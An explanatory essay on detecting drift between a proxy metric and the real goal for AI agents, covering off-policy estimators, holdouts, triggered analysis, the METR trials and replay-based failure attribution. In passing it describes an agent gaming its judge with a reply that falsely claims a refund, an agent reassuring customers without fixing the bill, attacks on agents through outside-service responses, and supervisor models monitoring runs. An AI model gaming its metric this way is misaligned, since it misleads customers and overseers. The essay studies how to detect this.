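Suppose the support agent sends the link with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2. About 10 of the 1,000 tickets get a link, and each of those tickets has a weight of 100. One more ticket that happens to stay closed adds 10 points to the estimate, and the standard error is about 28 points. Self-normalising reduces the standard error to about 13 points, which is too large to tell 80% from 64% with any confidence.

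Analysts often measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted rows that would give the same precision. For the always-link policy, it is 200 in the original log and 10 in this one.

If the agent never takes an action in some context, more of the same data won't show how that action would work there. Suppose half the tickets are about passwords and half are about bills, and the agent sends links only for passwords, with probability 0.4. It again sends about 200 links, each with a weight of 2.5, and 160 of those tickets stay closed. The basic estimate for always sending the link is 40%, which counts every billing ticket as a failure. The self-normalised estimate is 80%, which assumes that billing customers would behave like password customers. The log has no evidence for either assumption, because the agent never sent a link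 for a billing ticket.

One sign of missing overlap is that the weights average 0.5, when with full overlap they would average about 1. Self-normalising hides this sign, and Bottou and colleagues warn that it gives wrong results when the log leaves some situations poorly explored. They prefer to drop the rows with very large weights and put bounds on what is missing. Here, the remaining weights cover half of the new policy's behaviour. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the true closure rate lies between 40% and 90%, before allowing for sampling error. Collecting more tickets reduces the sampling error, but narrowing the 50-point range requires sending some links to billing customers.

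Long runs make overlap much harder. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the new policy has one definite choice at each step, and the logged agent makes the same choice with probability 0.8. A logged run matches at every step with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. All other runs have a weight of zero, so the estimator can use only about 11 or 12 of every 1,000 runs. With 50 steps, only about 1 run in 70,000 matches.

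### Unrecorded causes and reconstructed probabilities

An unrecorded cause of the choice can mislead an analyst even when the agent takes every action often. In three hours of Bing data, Bottou and colleagues found that users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad had a high estimated click probability and on 6.2% of the others, so a popular top ad seemed to help the one below. The pattern reversed, as in the kidney-stone figures, when they separated the pages by the second ad's own estimated click probability. Users then clicked the second ad less often when the top ad had a high estimate, at 4.8% against 5.1% where the second ad's estimate was low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high. Their likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on all ads.

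The same error could occur with the support log. In one hypothetical case, half of the tickets are simple, the agent sends links for 35% of simple tickets and 5% of hard ones, and the log does not record which tickets are simple. Of 1,000 tickets, 175 simple and 25 hard ones get the link, which solves 56 and 4 of them. An analyst who sees 200 links assumes a propensity of 0.2 for every ticket and again estimates that the link would solve 30% of problems. The link solves 32% of the simple tickets that get it and 16% of the hard ones, so the correct estimate for all tickets is the average, 24%.

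If the agent had logged the propensities it actually used, the weights would be 1/0.35 for simple tickets and 1/0.05 for hard ones. The estimate would then be (56/0.35 + 4/0.05) / 1,000 = 24%, which is correct even though the log still doesn't record which tickets were hard. This is a strong reason to log the probability when the choice is made instead of estimating it later with a fitted model, which can't account for anything the recorded context omits.

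Errors in the propensities also distort the estimate. If the true propensity is 0.2 but the analyst uses 0.25, the inverse-propensity estimate of closures falls from 80% to 64%, and the link no longer looks better than the current policy. Self-normalising removes an error that is the same in every row, but not one that varies with the kind of ticket.

### Picking the policy with the best estimate

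A company will usually evaluate many policies on one log and keep the one with the highest estimate. The estimate then becomes a measured outcome, and selecting on it produces the regressional effect described earlier. Suppose 20 policies would all keep 64% of tickets closed, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 75%. Estimates from the same log share some of their errors, which usually makes the effect smaller.

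Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and its size varies a good deal. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured it for doubly robust estimates on four datasets, using the same data to choose and score a policy. The estimates were 6.9% too high on one dataset and 23.6% too high on a synthetic one. The other two showed no upward bias.

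Poor overlap makes the curse worse, because a policy can get a high estimate from a few lucky rows with large weights. Bottou and colleagues therefore advise against maximising the raw estimate and instead maximise an estimate of the lower limit, which a policy cannot raise through behaviour that the log hardly covers. They also widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of policies compared.

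The simplest protection against the winner's curse is to choose the policy on one part of the log and score it on another. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the optimiser the contexts of the test rows but not their outcomes, which is enough to avoid the curse when the policy is scored by inverse-propensity weighting. But according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), scores that come only from a predictive model stay biased even when the models for choosing and scoring are trained on separate data, because the scoring model's errors go straight into the result.

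Correcting the estimate afterwards also has a drawback. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that common corrections increase its variance, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether the winner is worth deploying.

### Scoring language models from old replies

A language model's reply is a long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The arithmetic of the 20-step task therefore applies within a single reply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested how badly this affects the estimators, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models.

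The log came from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful model. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, a judge about 16 times cheaper, each scored every reply, and Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's scores as the true quality. They then compared 13 estimators by how often each put two policies in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. They averaged the results over different sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 labels.

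| Estimator | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting of logged replies | 38% |
| The same with smoothed weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% |
| Cheap judge on new replies, uncalibrated | 91% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights, adjusted for length | 94% |
| Cheap judge on new replies, calibrated and adjusted for length | 94% |

Part of the failure came from the propensities, which Landesberg and Narayan reconstructed by feeding each logged reply back into the models and reading off the token probabilities. For the copy that differed only in its random seed, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the log, but it was 26%. They attribute the loss to small inconsistencies in how the hosting service computes probabilities. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this kind of scoring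 for their chat models, so a company using those models could not reconstruct the probabilities this way.

The other cause of the failure was poor overlap between the logged replies and those the new policies would write. For the three policies that differed substantially from the logged model, the effective sample size was only 0.4% to 0.7% of the prompts, or 20 to 35 prompts. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the rankings were still no better than guessing. Smoothing can't make up for replies that the logged model rarely wrote. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell in the region that contains 90% of a new policy's replies, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log when this share is below 70%. They can't say how much of the failure came from each cause.

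The best results came from a method that scored new replies from each policy instead of using propensities. The cheap judge scored the replies, and a fitted curve used those scores to estimate the ones GPT-5 would give. The curve came from a labelled sample of the logged model's replies and allowed for length, since judges tend to favour long answers. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, this method ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost about $4 instead of $55.

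Calibration improved the rankings only a little, but it made the confidence intervals much more reliable. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the calibrated intervals, which also allowed for error in the fitted curve, contained it about 95% of the time.

One check in the procedure is close to a test for Goodhart drift. It compares the calibrated prediction with the expensive score on 50 to 200 replies from each new policy. For three policies, the average difference was near zero. For the unhelpful one, the prediction was 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale, so Landesberg and Narayan would not report an absolute score for it. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065. A company could repeat this check during training and watch whether the difference grows. That use is an inference, because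 they tested fixed policies, not successive stages of one.

These results measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people, and two OpenAI models may share preferences that human raters do not. The calibration also needs a representative labelled sample. In another experiment, the estimates were off by 0.14 when the labelled sample had 30% or 70% positive cases and the test data had 51%. Writing new replies helps only if somebody can judge their quality from the text. The support company can score a reply that nobody sent, but it can't observe whether the customer would have reopened the ticket.

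*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tries to make the log usable by changing what counts as overlap. It uses human judgements of an older model's replies to estimate how often people would prefer a newer model's replies to those of its competitors. The method converts each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, instead of comparing the probabilities of exact token sequences. It then weights the labelled replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's replies. As in a doubly robust estimator, it uses the weighted errors of several small judge models to correct their verdicts.

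The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points, when the method combines the small judges by a weighted vote.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Correction without weights | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

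The token probabilities were unavailable, so the first two methods used weights estimated by a classifier, which probably made them worse. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE led the doubly robust estimator and the correction without weights by only 2 to 4 points, while its error varied by about 8 points between repetitions. With a simpler representation of the text, the doubly robust estimator tied with OTROPE in one comparison and beat it in another.

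The method assumes that a judge makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. An agent that games its judge may break that assumption, because a reply that falsely claims to have issued a refund can look much like one that truthfully reports a refund.

### Agents that take many steps

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) avoids the problem of long text by evaluating only two choices per turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The coach could search the web, run code on data from a user's wearable device, or send email. Seven students used it for several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies.

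Ozolcer and Bae estimated that always using a tool would give the highest total reward, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. The confidence intervals overlap, and the interval for always using a tool extends down to 0.001. Always using a tool also leads only in this total, which weights the parts of the reward differently for users with high and low health literacy. Never using a tool did better on the unweighted score for tool results and engagement (0.328 to 0.229) and slightly better on satisfaction.

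The estimates behind the average also varied widely between users. With constant tool use, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, and 0.5 higher for people with high literacy and low confidence. The seven users were split into four groups, with fewer than two people per group on average, so these figures are a reason to look at subgroups but aren't evidence of how they differ.

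The system had not recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae fitted a model to reconstruct them. The model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 points for the choice of style. An error of 16 points would turn a propensity of 0.2 into 0.36 and nearly halve the weight. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation.

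*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whole runs with a simulator instead of the weights. The simulator, trained on logged runs, predicts what an agent will observe after each action. The new agent acts in this simulator, which generates each observation by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Another network predicts the reward. The tests covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, all in text.

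In these tasks, the ratio between a run's probability under the new agent and under the old one varied by 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so importance weighting was unlikely to work. To get agents of known quality, Liu and colleagues replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of published agents' actions with random ones. They ran each version in the real environment and checked whether the estimates ranked the versions in the same order as the real results. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders match, and −1 means they are reversed.

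| Method | Average rank correlation | Range over six settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 to 0.40 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 to 0.21 |

Two other methods, which learn to predict the total reward from the log, averaged close to zero. Self-normalised weighting beat the simulator in one setting, but Liu and colleagues attribute its high scores to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

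The evidence for the simulator is thin. Five of the six settings compare only five versions of an agent, and in one of those the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The versions differed mainly in how randomly they acted, which is easier to detect than skilled gaming of the score. The test also covered only the agents' ranking, so it does not show that the simulator can measure the size of a gap between M and G. The simulator was trained on old runs, so if a new agent finds an exploit that no logged agent tried, the simulator has no example of what the environment would do next.

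## What do control groups and records of a second system's choices show?

A company that randomly assigns some tickets to its human staff can observe how tickets turn out without the agent instead of estimating this from an old log. In the earlier comparison, with 1,000 tickets in each group, the agent's estimated effect on the closure rate was 18 percentage points. The standard error is about 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 14 to 22 points.

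To look for drift, the company has to measure both M and G in both groups, and do so more than once. Suppose it had kept such a holdout during the six months in which M rose from 75% to 90%:

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: stayed closed | 75% | 90% |
| Agent: solved | 70% | 71% |
| Holdout: stayed closed | 62% | 70% |
| Holdout: solved | 60% | 60% |

The gap between M and G grew by 14 points on the agent's tickets and by 8 points in the holdout, where staff were neither trained nor paid on M. Something that affected both groups, such as the company moving the "reopen" button, probably explains the 8 points, which leaves 6 for the agent. If the company phoned 1,000 customers for each of the four "solved" figures, the standard error of the 6 points would be about 3, so the evidence would be barely strong enough to rule out chance.

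The 6 points might also have come from something other than training. Customers might have become more reluctant to write back to a machine, regardless of its version. To isolate the effect of training, the company could assign a random share of tickets to a frozen copy of the first month's agent.

A holdout also doesn't show how well the support desk would do without the agent. If the agent handles 90% of tickets, the staff have more time for each of the remaining 10%, and may do better on them than they would if they handled every ticket.

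### Comparing only the cases where two systems differ

Two versions of an agent will often do the same thing. Suppose that after another month of training, the company randomly divides 40,000 tickets equally between the new version and the old one, and the two would choose different actions on only 5% of the tickets. The change has no effect on the other 95%, but random variation in their outcomes still makes its effect on the 5% harder to detect.

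Triggered analysis leaves those tickets out. Schultzberg and Ankargren describe in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis* how Spotify does this for personalised search. The system sends each query to both models and logs their responses. Analysts discard the queries where the responses match, and for the rest they measure whether users found what they were looking for. The log identifies the relevant queries, but comparing outcomes still depends on random assignment, because each user sees only one model's results.

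For the support company, about 1,000 tickets in each group would trigger, meaning that the two versions chose different actions. Suppose the results on these tickets are:

| Triggered tickets | Old version | New version | Effect | Effect on all tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed closed | 70% | 80% | +10 points | +0.5 points |
| Solved | 60% | 50% | −10 points | −0.5 points |

The last column multiplies the effect by the 5% trigger rate, a step called dilution. The result is the change the company should expect across all its tickets if it adopts the new version.

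Dilution also shrinks the error. With n cases per group and an outcome variance of σ², a plain comparison of all cases has a variance of 2σ²/n. If a share r of cases triggers, a comparison of only those cases has a variance of 2σ²/(rn). Dilution multiplies this estimate by r and its variance by r², which gives a variance of r × 2σ²/n, or r times that of the plain comparison. Deng and colleagues' Airbnb paper gives the resulting rule of thumb that a trigger rate of 5% cuts the variance roughly twentyfold. In the example, the standard error for closures falls from 0.43 to 0.10 points, which makes an effect of 0.5 points easy to detect.

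The saving is even more useful for G, which is expensive to measure. Phoning the 2,000 customers whose tickets triggered would give a more precise estimate than phoning all 40,000. A company with a limited budget for an independent measure could therefore spend it on the cases where a new version differs from the old one.

Simple dilution fails for some averages. Deng and Hu give an example with two search users. A new feature saves the first user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, an average of 50 per session. It saves the second user 20 milliseconds in one of ten sessions, an average of 2. The average saving per user is therefore 26 milliseconds. But simple dilution multiplies the average saving in triggered sessions (60) by the average trigger rate (30%) and gets 18. This is too low because the user with the larger saving also triggers the feature more often. Schultzberg and Ankargren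 recommend treating triggered results mainly as strong evidence of the direction of a change, not as precise estimates of its size.

The company must also decide what counts as a difference. Language models rarely write the same reply twice, so comparing the exact text would trigger on almost every ticket. Comparing types of action, such as a refund or a help article, keeps the trigger rate low but misses any effect of a change in tone. Deng and Hu suggest comparing the two groups on the cases that did not trigger. If the new version does better or worse there too, the trigger has missed part of the change.

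### When the two groups log the trigger differently

Triggered analysis is valid only if a unit's group does not affect whether it triggers. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) formally assumes that whether a unit triggers does not depend on its own assignment or any other unit's.

The assumption is easy to violate by accident. In an example from *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022), users in the treatment group have to download a configuration file before they can see a new video, while the control group needs no file. If the system records treated users only after the download, it loses those whose download failed but keeps similar people in the control group. Schultzberg and Ankargren describe a change that makes a page load slightly more slowly. Some impatient users leave before they scroll down to the part that counts as exposure, so the treatment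 group ends up more patient on average.

Such an error can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 70% of the relevant tickets stay closed under both the old and new versions of the support agent. The new version begins with a clarifying question, and the system logs the trigger only after the customer answers it. Of 1,000 customers, 150 leave without answering, and only 30 of their tickets stay closed. Among the 850 tickets that are logged, 670 stay closed, or 79%. The new version appears to be 9 points better because the log omits 120 of the 300 tickets that did not stay closed.

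Missing cases can show up as a difference between the groups' counts. With equal assignment, both groups should trigger about equally often, and a difference as large as 850 to 1,000 would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 experiments. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) uses a chi-squared test to detect such imbalances and reports that finding their cause is harder. At Spotify, the most common cause is badly designed exposure filters. Equal counts don't prove that a comparison is fair, because a change could add as many cases of one kind as it removes of another.

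The support company can avoid much of this trouble by running both versions on the customer's opening message and logging the trigger before either reply goes out. Later messages are less suitable because by then the customer is responding to only one of the versions.

This isn't possible for opt-in features, because nobody knows who in the control group would have accepted. Deng and colleagues instead use the people in the treatment group who declined, whom the feature cannot have affected. They reweight the control group to resemble these people and compare the two. The true difference should be zero, so any difference is presumably noise, and part of the same noise distorts the main comparison. Subtracting a suitable multiple of this difference from the main comparison reduced the variance by a factor of 60 in one real experiment. The method depends on accurate reweighting, which they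 can partly test.

### What the shadow log lacks

Without random assignment, a shadow log can only set limits on how well the second system would have done, because its choices never took effect. Suppose the new version only drafts replies, and the log shows that the two versions disagree on 5% of tickets and that 70% of those tickets stayed closed under the old version. Under the new version, the share could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Switching could therefore lower the overall closure rate by as much as 3.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1.5.

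These limits are sometimes enough for a decision. A company that would adopt the new version only for a gain of at least 2 points can reject it without an experiment if the upper limit is below that. But the limits do not show which version is better, and they widen as the two versions disagree more. They are also unreliable for long tasks, because once the live agent acts differently from the second system, the second system is reacting to a situation that it might never have produced.

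People can sometimes judge an alternative that never took effect. For example, a customer can say whether an article they never received looks worth reading. An audit of Twitter used such judgements.

### Two timelines for the same Twitter users

Twitter's main timeline ranked posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, the ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Here M is engagement. G is harder to define, but one reasonable version is showing people what they want to see.

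Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. They then showed each participant both sets mixed in random order, and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

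The table gives the average difference between the ranked and the chronological timelines, in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological timeline.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. They made readers feel worse about that side by 0.17, but also slightly happier (0.12), so the algorithm did not select only for unpleasant content. Milli and colleagues had registered these comparisons in advance.

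Twitter's own randomised experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. But the ranked timeline barely improved satisfaction overall and reduced it for political tweets.

The audit tests directly for drift because it combines a record of both alternatives with a measure the ranking wasn't trained to raise. Each person judged both timelines at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain the result. The chronological timeline also controls for whom each person follows. Without it, the anger in the ranked timeline might only reflect a taste for angry accounts. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, made a similar comparison and also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets. But as Milli and colleagues point out, users might want the more emotional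 posts from the accounts they follow, so showing that the algorithm works against their wishes also requires asking about their preferences, as the audit did.

The test covers one moment, so it compares the results of optimisation with a baseline but can't show a gap growing. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because recommendations affect whom people follow and authors may learn to write what the ranking rewards. If so, the baseline already contains some of the drift, and the true effect may be larger. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about each tweet differs from scrolling past it. Anyone who trusts what people do over what they say, as economists often do, will doubt that the survey measures G at all.

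The effects on feelings may also be brief. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over up to three months.

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked timeline. The reduction came mostly from removing tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The third timeline scores well on the survey by construction, so the researchers had to judge it by other outcomes.

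### How METR's trials lost their baseline

A holdout requires people willing to work without the agent. METR's trials of AI coding tools show the effects of a shortage of such people. Nobody trained the tools on the trials' results, so the trials are evidence about baselines but not about drift.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

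Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

A company that counted lines of code instead would have recorded a large gain, because the developers wrote 47% more lines per predicted hour of work when AI was allowed. Counting completed tasks could also mislead if people with AI split their work into more pieces, but fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss prevented this.

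Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to programming in general. These developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for the AI to contribute.

Even this trial was missing some tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he did not submit tasks he considered too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work, where he thought AI might have helped more.

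In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A negative number means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
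| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but selection bias is a bigger problem than sampling error. METR (2026) calls the data unreliable because the developers and tasks in the trial no longer represented normal work. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

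Random assignment can't correct for developers' choices about which tasks to submit, since it applies only to the tasks they do submit. Suppose AI reduces the time needed for half of a developer's work by 4% and for the other half by 50%, for an average saving of 27%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 4%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true savings.

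Other problems affected the comparison after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest of them, working without AI looks faster than it is. Some found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running, so the reported times could be too high or too low. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so the comparison was not always between equivalent results.

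METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, based partly on conversations with them, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Some developers report very large time savings, but the first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. METR expects the selection to get worse as the tools improve. A voluntary holdout is therefore most likely to fail when people depend heavily on the agent, which is also when misjudging the agent would do the most harm.

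All the remedies METR is considering have problems. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make developers less selective about tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

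Existing data can also provide a baseline. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing those that had adopted them with those that had not yet done so. No firm had to give up the tools, but the method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. They found that the tools increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision.

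Researchers can also estimate an effect without a comparison group, but the result then depends heavily on the measure. The AI company Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used economic models to infer from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, but in METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote more lines and took longer to finish.

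## What does replaying a run with one thing changed show?

Fork-and-replay restarts a software agent from a recorded step with one thing changed, so an engineer can see how the same task would have gone differently. METR's trials couldn't show this for programmers, because a programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Agents choose partly at random, so the engineer has to replay the run many times with and without the change and compare how often it ends well.

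Reading the finished log takes less work than replaying the run, but it is an unreliable way to find the step that mattered. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best automated judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Counting cases in logs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that, in a collection of attacks on AI agents, 85% of the successful ones arrived through responses from outside services. But about 85% of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the figure doesn't show whether the route is especially dangerous.

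### Redrawing one step

Shah's open-source tool records the exact state from which the agent made each decision: its instructions, the tools available and all earlier messages. The user supplies a function that scores the outcome of a run between 0 and 1. At any step, the tool can make one of five changes:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model (resampling)
- force a particular action
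- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the earlier messages
- switch to a different model from that step on

The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. After many continuations, the tool reports the share that ended badly, with a confidence interval.

Resampling lets the agent choose again in the same situation. Suppose the support agent takes three steps on a billing ticket. It opens the customer's account, chooses to reassure the customer instead of investigating the charge, and writes the reply. The bill stays wrong. Suppose the agent chooses to reassure 60% of the time, and this choice alone decides whether the bill stays wrong.

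| Step redrawn | Continuations that end badly | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | 60% | −40 points |
| Choosing to reassure | 60% | −40 points |
| Writing the reply | 100% | 0 |

Opening the account doesn't affect the bill, but redrawing that step seems to help as much as redrawing the choice to reassure, because the agent then makes that choice again too. Shah therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the choice to reassure, and the outcome is settled after it.

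The rule selects the last detectable effect rather than the largest, so the result can depend on the number of replays. If the agent changed its mind while writing the reply in 3% of cases, 20 replays would probably not reveal this, and the rule would select the choice. Several hundred replays would reveal it, and the rule would select the reply instead.

### Dividing the blame between two steps

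Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the bill stays wrong only if the agent both skips the billing record and picks a reply that closes the ticket. The agent did both in the recorded run, but on a redraw it makes each mistake independently with probability 0.3. Redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, so together they account for 91 percentage points.

Redrawing either step while keeping the mistake in the other cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points per step. The two effects add up to 140 points, more than the 91-point drop from redrawing both steps. If the engineer instead starts with both steps redrawn and puts one mistake back, the failure rate rises from 9% to 30%, an effect of only 21 points per step and 42 in total.

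The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be put back. For two steps this gives (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points each, which add up to 91.

Shah tested the method on an artificial model in which two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was irrelevant. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, and they summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. In another artificial model, the point-of-commitment rule found the one step that mattered. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not how well the tool performs on real agents. Its demonstrations use imitation tools because replaying a run can't undo a real refund or email. The method can also require a lot of computation. The number of possible combinations doubles with every step and exceeds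 a million at 20 steps, so the tool samples some orderings, up to a fixed limit.

### Why a replay needs a placebo

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this with a placebo run. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where a worker agent issues refunds, corrects stock records and emails customers. When the worker fails a task, a second model reads the log and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores that step, carries out the replacement and lets the same worker continue five times. It then restores the step again, repeats the worker's original action and runs five more continuations. The score is

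causal repair = (1/k) × Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where t is the step, a′ the replacement, aₜ the original action and k = 5. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is the placebo.

When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo correction, a model that proposed useless replacements could have received credit for those recoveries.

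In one task the worker sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in all five continuations. Only one of the five placebo runs succeeded, so these models scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. All five of its continuations failed, while three of the five placebo runs from that step succeeded, so it scored −60. The placebo has to start at the same step as the change because the chance of recovery can vary from step to step. With five runs each, though, some of the difference between the two placebos may be luck.

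Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. They kept a failure only if the worker had failed at least two of three attempts and rarely recovered after a restart. Grok 4.7 did best, with +51.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with +32.3. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. The ranking also depended on settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached +47.4 when it could reason for longer. There were five failures that no model repaired.

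A repair can work without identifying the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model repairing the run can make the agent read the policy or correct the payment, and either repair may earn full credit. That is enough for an operator who wants the task done, but a company investigating drift also wants to know why its agent started skipping the policy, and it can't learn that from a successful repair at step 40.

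The same experiment tested whether models that explain failures well can also prevent them. As supervisors, the models watched a run unfold without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action just before a refund, email or other irreversible act. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when explaining and +30.6 when supervising, a significant drop of about 14.5 points. It tended to step in early and make the worker read something, which left the worker free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models showed no significant difference. This evidence comes from one model in one simulated workplace, where a single worker produced two thirds of the failures, but it gives a reason to test a monitor on live runs before relying on it.

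### When the restored run differs from the original

A placebo run can't reveal every error in the restored state, because the altered runs start from that same state. If the state is wrong, the comparison between them may still be fair, but the result applies to a slightly different situation from the one in the log.

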